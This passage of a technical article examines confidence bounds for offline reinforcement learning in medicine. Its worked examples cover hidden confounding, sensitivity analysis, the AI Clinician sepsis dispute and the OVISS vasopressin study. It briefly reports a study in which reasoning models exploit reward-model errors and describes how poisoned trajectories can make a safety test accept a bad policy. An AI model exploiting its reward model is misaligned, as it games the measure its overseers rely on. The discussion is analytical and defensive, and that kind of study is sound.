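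The multiplier doesn't come from a chosen error probability either. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried 4 and 8 on the mazes and reported the better results. If the disagreement were a true standard error and errors were normal, a multiplier of 4 would correspond to an error probability of about 3 in 100,000. They used such large values because the resulting policies performed well in the simulator. UNIQ's settings were 0 and 0.5. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead makes the error probability δ an input to the value function, so that each predicted bound refers to a stated level. The learned bound still has to meet that level in practice.

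Lower bounds that are valid for each action separately would not be valid for the action the policy chooses, because the policy chooses the action with the highest bound. Choosing among whole policies causes the same problem. With 100 equally good actions and independent 95% lower bounds, at least one bound is almost certain to be above the true value, so the chosen action's bound is almost certain to be too high.

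Errors shared by the networks worsen the policy's choice of actions, because the policy disproportionately chooses those whose uncertainty the ensemble has understated. If the networks all overestimate an action by 0.3 but their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.05, a penalty of two standard deviations removes just 0.1 of the excess. The policy is then likely to choose that action, while it ignores any action that the networks all underestimate by 0.3.

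Researchers usually judge these algorithms by the scores of the learned policies, and seldom measure how often the penalised values fall below the true ones. In a simulator, they could measure this by starting many trajectories from the same state and action, following the policy from there, and comparing the average return with the penalised value. The comparison should use actions that the policy actually chooses, because the penalised values could be reliable lower bounds for typical logged actions but not for the chosen ones.

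*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to check a value function's predictions using logged data. For example, among states that a model values at about 0.7, the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, under the policy being evaluated, should average about 0.7. If it doesn't, the method adjusts the predictions. The check can reveal systematic errors in a value function, but it doesn't test whether an ensemble's disagreement matches the size of its errors.

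*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks candidate treatments with an ensemble whose members each produce two value estimates. It averages each estimate over the members, takes the lower average as the treatment's value, and reports the gap between the two averages. The paper describes this gap as a ranking signal and states that it is neither calibrated uncertainty nor a probability that the treatment is safe.

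### What the policy still needs before deployment

A pessimistic policy learned from a small log can be worse than the policy it would replace, even though the penalties were designed for small logs. In Chenreddy and Delage's tests on CartPole with 1,000 logged transitions, the five pessimistic methods scored between 74 and 79 on average, while the behaviour policies averaged 90. With 10,000 transitions, all five beat the behaviour policies.

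The policy therefore needs the same held-out safety test as any other candidate. The analyst has to choose β, the number of networks and any diversity setting without using the test data. In the simulator studies, researchers could run policies with many settings and report the best, but a hospital has to choose by estimated value and will sometimes choose poorly.

A test result applies only to the policy that the analyst tested. If the policy continues to learn after deployment, it becomes a different policy, and its cautious start may not keep it safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then train further on new feedback from a learned reward model. The paper finds cases where a more conservative first stage leads the model to exploit errors in the reward model more during the second, although researchers commonly assume that it makes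 the second stage safer. A hospital that lets its dosing policy keep learning would need to test each new version before using it on patients.

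## Assumptions that an interval does not check

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between logs collected the same way, but not for a fault they all share. With such a fault, more data narrows the interval around a wrong value, which can make a bad policy more likely to pass the safety test.

### Hidden causes

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the log does not record severity. Doctors can see it, and they give a high dose to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. The high dose raises every patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, but in the log it seems to lower that chance.

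| | Severely ill | Other patients | All patients in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the high dose | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Recovery on the low dose | 30% | 80% | 70% |

Patients on the low dose recover more often because few of them were severely ill to begin with. A learning algorithm would therefore propose the low dose for everyone. That policy's estimated value is about 0.70, but its true value is 0.55, worse than the doctors' 0.60.

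| Patients in the log | Typical 95% interval for the low-dose policy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 4,000 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| 40,000 | 0.694 to 0.706 |

With 40 patients, the interval is wide enough to include the true value, and the policy typically fails a safety test that compares it with the doctors' results, but it typically passes with 400 or more.

Severity is a *confounder* here, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the log recorded it, the analyst could weight the severely ill patients on the low dose by 5 and the others by 1.25, and the estimate would be close to 0.55. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical calculation can show that a log contains every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether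 it does.

When the data contain sequences of decisions, an analyst can partly check for hidden factors. If a hidden factor persists, past observations help to predict the next one even when the analyst knows the current state, which violates the Markov assumption. Shi describes a simulation in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and an agent can listen for it, with a 15% chance of mishearing. With at least 100 trajectories, a test of the Markov assumption nearly always detected the hidden information, even when the state covered up to seven time steps. When the record included the tiger's position, the test raised few false alarms. The test could still miss a hidden factor with weak effects, and it cannot help when each patient receives only one decision.

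### How sensitivity analysis widens an interval

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden information influenced treatment and calculates the range of policy values that this limit allows. A common limit, Λ, is the largest factor by which hidden information could have raised or lowered a patient's odds of receiving the logged treatment.

In the dosing example, half of the patients received the low dose, so the odds appear to be 1 to 1 and each patient on that dose has a weight of 2. If the true odds could be anywhere between 1/Λ and Λ, the correct weight lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. The lowest possible value comes from giving the smallest weight to every patient who recovered and the largest to every patient who did not:

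0.7(1 + 1/Λ) / [ 0.7(1 + 1/Λ) + 0.3(1 + Λ) ] = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3Λ).

Swapping the weights gives the highest possible value, 0.7Λ / (0.7Λ + 0.3).

| Λ | Range for the low-dose policy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

The true Λ is 4, because the odds of receiving the low dose were 1 to 4 for severely ill patients and 4 to 1 for the others. The analyst doesn't know this, but can see that the apparent improvement is fragile, because a Λ of only 1.56 would bring the lower end down to the doctors' 0.60.

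This range does not shrink as the log grows. In a finite log, its ends also have sampling error, so the analyst needs a confidence bound on the lower end. The analyst can't determine Λ from the data, but can compare it with the influence of recorded factors. If leaving out blood pressure changes patients' estimated odds of treatment by up to two times, then Λ = 2 allows for a hidden factor about as influential as blood pressure.

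Hidden confounding is harder to bound over many decisions, a problem that *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) addresses. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and Λ is only 1.1 at each step. The largest possible weight for a trajectory is then 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times the smallest, and a policy with an estimated recovery rate of 0.70 could have a true rate as low as 0.26. The range is much narrower if hidden information plausibly affected only one decision, such as the choice of the first treatment.

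Another approach uses other measurements as stand-ins for the hidden factor. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops such a method and tries it on a sepsis simulator that hides whether a patient has diabetes in a quarter of cases. The method replaces the assumption that nothing is hidden with assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to the hidden factor.

### Faults in the records

Adequate support is easier to check, because an analyst can count how often doctors chose the candidate policy's actions. The analyst should count separately within groups of similar patients, since doctors may have given a treatment to 5% of all patients but to no kidney patients.

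The recorded action probabilities must also be right. If the log gives the probability of a high dose as 0.05 but doctors really gave it to 10% of patients, every weight is twice as large as it should be, and so is the estimated value. The average weight would be about 2 instead of 1, which would reveal the mistake. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average, but computing it separately for each action and patient group can help reveal them. Small errors in the recorded probabilities lowered coverage in Mandyam and colleagues' inventory test.

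Tampering is more dangerous because an attacker can put false data where the weights are largest. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that a few corrupted trajectories can make a safety test accept a bad policy. In the earlier example of 20 decisions with two equally likely actions, a trajectory that matches the candidate at every decision has a weight of 1,048,576. Adding three such trajectories, each with a return of 1, to a log of 10,000 that has no genuine match raises Student's t lower bound to about 16, although no policy can be worth more than 1.

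One defence against false trajectories is to cap the weight that any one trajectory can have. If the cap is 100 and returns lie between 0 and 1, three false trajectories in 10,000 can raise the estimate by at most 0.03. With Hoeffding's bound, whose width doesn't depend on the observed returns, an analyst can allow for them by raising the required performance by 0.03. The analyst still has to guess how many trajectories an attacker could corrupt, and a low cap makes it harder for good policies to pass.

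### Changing conditions and adaptive logs

An interval computed from logged data applies to the future only if the environment stays the same. Suppose recovery on a drug falls steadily from 70% to 60% over five years as bacteria become resistant, and the log has 2,000 patients from each year. The pooled interval runs from about 64% to 66%, which makes the drug look better than an alternative with a 62% recovery rate. Using only the last year gives a wider interval, from 58% to 62%, but it is centred on the current rate of 60%. Comparing estimates by year can reveal such a trend, but not a change that begins after deployment.

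Gazi and colleagues expect such changes to be common in digital health, where the technology and its users can change considerably within a few years. A candidate policy therefore needs monitoring after release, and a safety test becomes less informative as conditions change.

Most intervals also assume that trajectories are independent. Logs from adaptive systems violate this assumption because earlier results determine later actions. Suppose a hospital gives treatment A to ten patients and treatment B to ten others, then gives the next 10,000 whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. A's true recovery rate is 60% and B's is 40%. The hospital picks B about 19% of the time, so the expected recovery rate is about 0.56. But a single log gives an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.61 if the hospital picked A, or 0.39 to 0.41 if it picked B. Neither interval contains 0.56, because the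 ordinary formula treats the 10,000 results as independent even though they all depend on one choice.

*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to build intervals for the value of adaptive algorithms like this one. The method estimates each action's rewards from the log, runs the algorithm many times in a simulator based on those estimates, and widens the interval to allow for errors in the estimates. In large samples the intervals reach the stated coverage if the logging policy keeps trying every action often enough. The hospital above fails that condition because its log never has more than ten patients on the treatment it rejected. The sequential method of Whitehouse and colleagues is one remedy when the candidate policy is fixed and the log is adaptive.

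### How the AI Clinician study used its bounds

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can cause low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for both doses from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They assigned every four-hour period to one of 750 patient states and one of 25 dose combinations. The reward was +100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

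Komorowski and colleagues learned 500 policies, each from a random 80% of the data, and evaluated each on the remaining 20% with self-normalised importance sampling and the bootstrap. They then chose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound, which was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors. Selecting the best of 500 bounds makes the chosen policy's bound too high, but they also tested that policy on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. The median bootstrap estimate there was 84.5 for the policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for the doctors (54.7 to 58.8).

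These values imply an implausible reduction in deaths. The study used a discount factor of 0.99, so after a typical stay of about 14 steps, survival is worth about 87 points. The doctors' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4%, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. The policy would have to prevent roughly nine deaths in ten by changing only two treatments. This conversion assumes stays of similar length in both databases, but such a large gain is a good reason to distrust the estimate, however narrow its interval.

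Some of the problem comes from the weights. If the policy always followed its own recommendation, every patient whose doctors departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy follows its recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. A single disagreement still makes a trajectory nearly 2,400 times less likely under the policy, so most of the weight usually goes to the few patients whose treatment matched the policy at almost every step.

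### Objections and replies

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. With 30 patients and an observed survival rate of 80%, a 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%. The paper's warning came partly from the AI Clinician's own team, since Komorowski and Celi co-wrote it.

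In their 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so the algorithm recommends an option that doctors rarely tried. How treatments were coded also mattered. An algorithm that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator used ventilation too often, because it had no other way to help those who needed more care. The problem disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors.

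The coding of patients' states mattered just as much. Gottesman and colleagues sorted measurements into 100 groups and repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. An interval computed for one policy does not include this variation.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. They blamed the evaluation method, which gives little weight to patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy, who are often the hardest cases. They also objected to dividing the records into four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one period, the record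 may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, so the algorithm may learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that this doesn't explain the high value of their own policy, because that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That is a fair answer to the charge that the policy benefits from leaving patients untreated. But their explanation also implies that the 750 states do not separate healthy patients from sick ones well enough to evaluate the no-drug policy. The same states could bias the AI policy's estimate in some other way.

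They also showed that their model reproduces the doctors' results, with a simulated mortality of 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. This match is weak evidence that the model is accurate for a different policy. In the dosing example, a model fitted to the log exactly predicts the doctors' overall recovery rate of 60% but gets the direction of the dose's effect wrong.

Komorowski and colleagues defended the policy's support more successfully. They had excluded rarely observed transitions, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But in the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had, and over a whole stay, a policy that often recommends treatments only a minority of patients received soon departs from what doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that four-hour time steps are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

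Komorowski and colleagues were also right to question how much the replication by Jeter and colleagues could prove. It used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so its policy was different and its patients were sicker. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to treat patients, and Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing.

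### What later sepsis studies found

Running a policy in a simulator can reveal errors that hospital records cannot. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag (2019) in which importance sampling and a learned model both gave optimistic estimates for a sepsis policy that performed poorly when run in the simulator.

*Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the analyst's choice of evaluation measure and definitions of states, actions and rewards. A policy that beats the doctors under one reasonable set of definitions may therefore not beat them under another.

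An off-policy interval describes a policy that someone follows exactly, but doctors may ignore or modify a deployed policy's advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians responded to a sepsis treatment tool based on the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared how often critical care physicians made optimal choices in individual cases with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. Both studies measured decisions, so they can't show whether patients survive more often.

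### What the vasopressin intervals support

A larger and more recent study, OVISS, concerns the narrower question of when to give vasopressin to patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually start with another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and disagree about when to add vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add it from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of the patients at those 227 hospitals, whereas doctors gave it to 31%.

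The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients, the difference was 15, with an interval of −48 to 129. The much narrower interval in the larger sample makes chance variation between patients an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it doesn't rule out hidden confounding or a poor choice of reward.

A gain of 31 points in reward cannot be converted into lives saved. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review on a website for intensive care clinicians, lists the reward's components. A death costs 20 points, each hour survived earns 1, and improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose earn between 1 and 3. Counting only death and survival, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S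 of AI*, add that small hourly rewards can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death.

A reward based only on survival gives little information about each decision, one of Jeter and colleagues' complaints about the AI Clinician. But rewarding short-term improvements can mislead, and Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. Repeating the analysis with other rewards is a sensible check. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the components of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour periods, the results were no longer statistically significant.

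They also analysed mortality directly. In the hours when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Mortality is easier to interpret than the reward, but this analysis still compares patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. The log did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, either of which could affect both treatment and survival.

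Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore calculated an *E-value*, the strength of association that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and death to explain the result entirely. For a common outcome, the usual formula takes the square root of the odds ratio, inverts it if it is below 1, and uses the result R in

E = R + √( R(R − 1) ).

An odds ratio of 0.81 gives R = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the published figure. A weaker confounder could still change the conclusion by moving the interval to include no effect. The end of the interval closest to no effect, 0.91, gives an E-value of only about 1.27. Associations of that size with infection source or treatment speed are quite plausible.

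They also checked an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, whether deaths fell in odd or even time periods, and found no significant association. But an unrecorded illness would raise the risk of death in both odd and even periods, so this check can't detect the most worrying kind of confounding.

The logged data may also provide too little support for evaluating the rule. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended. The Bottom Line warns that such poor overlap can give a few patients very large weights, and that the study's capping of these weights may add bias. The learning algorithm could also choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

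Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, so the benefit in OVISS is larger than they would expect. Those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug rather than when to start it, and better timing could increase its benefit. But observational data on timing are easy to misread. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes higher mortality among patients who started vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses, and attributes it to how ill they already were.

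The OVISS intervals are a good reason to test earlier vasopressin in a trial, as Kalimouttou and colleagues recommend doing before any bedside use. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a related trial, now under way in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine-equivalent dose and starting it at a dose four times higher, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. Random assignment removes the hidden confounding that OVISS could not exclude. But the trial compares two fixed thresholds, so even a clear benefit from starting early would not validate the learned rule.

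### Reading the influential records

When a few dozen patients determine an estimate, clinicians can read their records. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) proposes showing experts the logged transitions that affect the estimate most. A simple way to find influential patients is to remove each one in turn and recalculate the estimate. Suppose a self-normalised estimate of survival is 0.70, and one surviving patient has 20% of the total weight. Without that patient, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.625. If the baseline is 0.65, the decision depends on that patient's record, because removing it moves the estimate from above the baseline to below it.

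A clinician may recognise a faulty reading, a missing dose or a decision that the state can't explain. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for more than ten hours while doctors barely changed the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues looked at the same chart, suspected some unrecorded reason and suggested that the patient perhaps should not have been in the data. If such a patient had a large weight, the analyst would need to find out that reason before trusting the estimate.

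Expert review can't find patients who are missing from the log, and a confounder that slightly affects everyone may not stand out in any one record. Deleting records because they lower the candidate policy's estimated value would bias the estimate. Reviewers should therefore judge records without seeing the outcome or whether each patient raises or lowers the estimate, and turn any problem they find into a general exclusion rule. The analyst can then apply that rule to fresh data and run the safety test on it.
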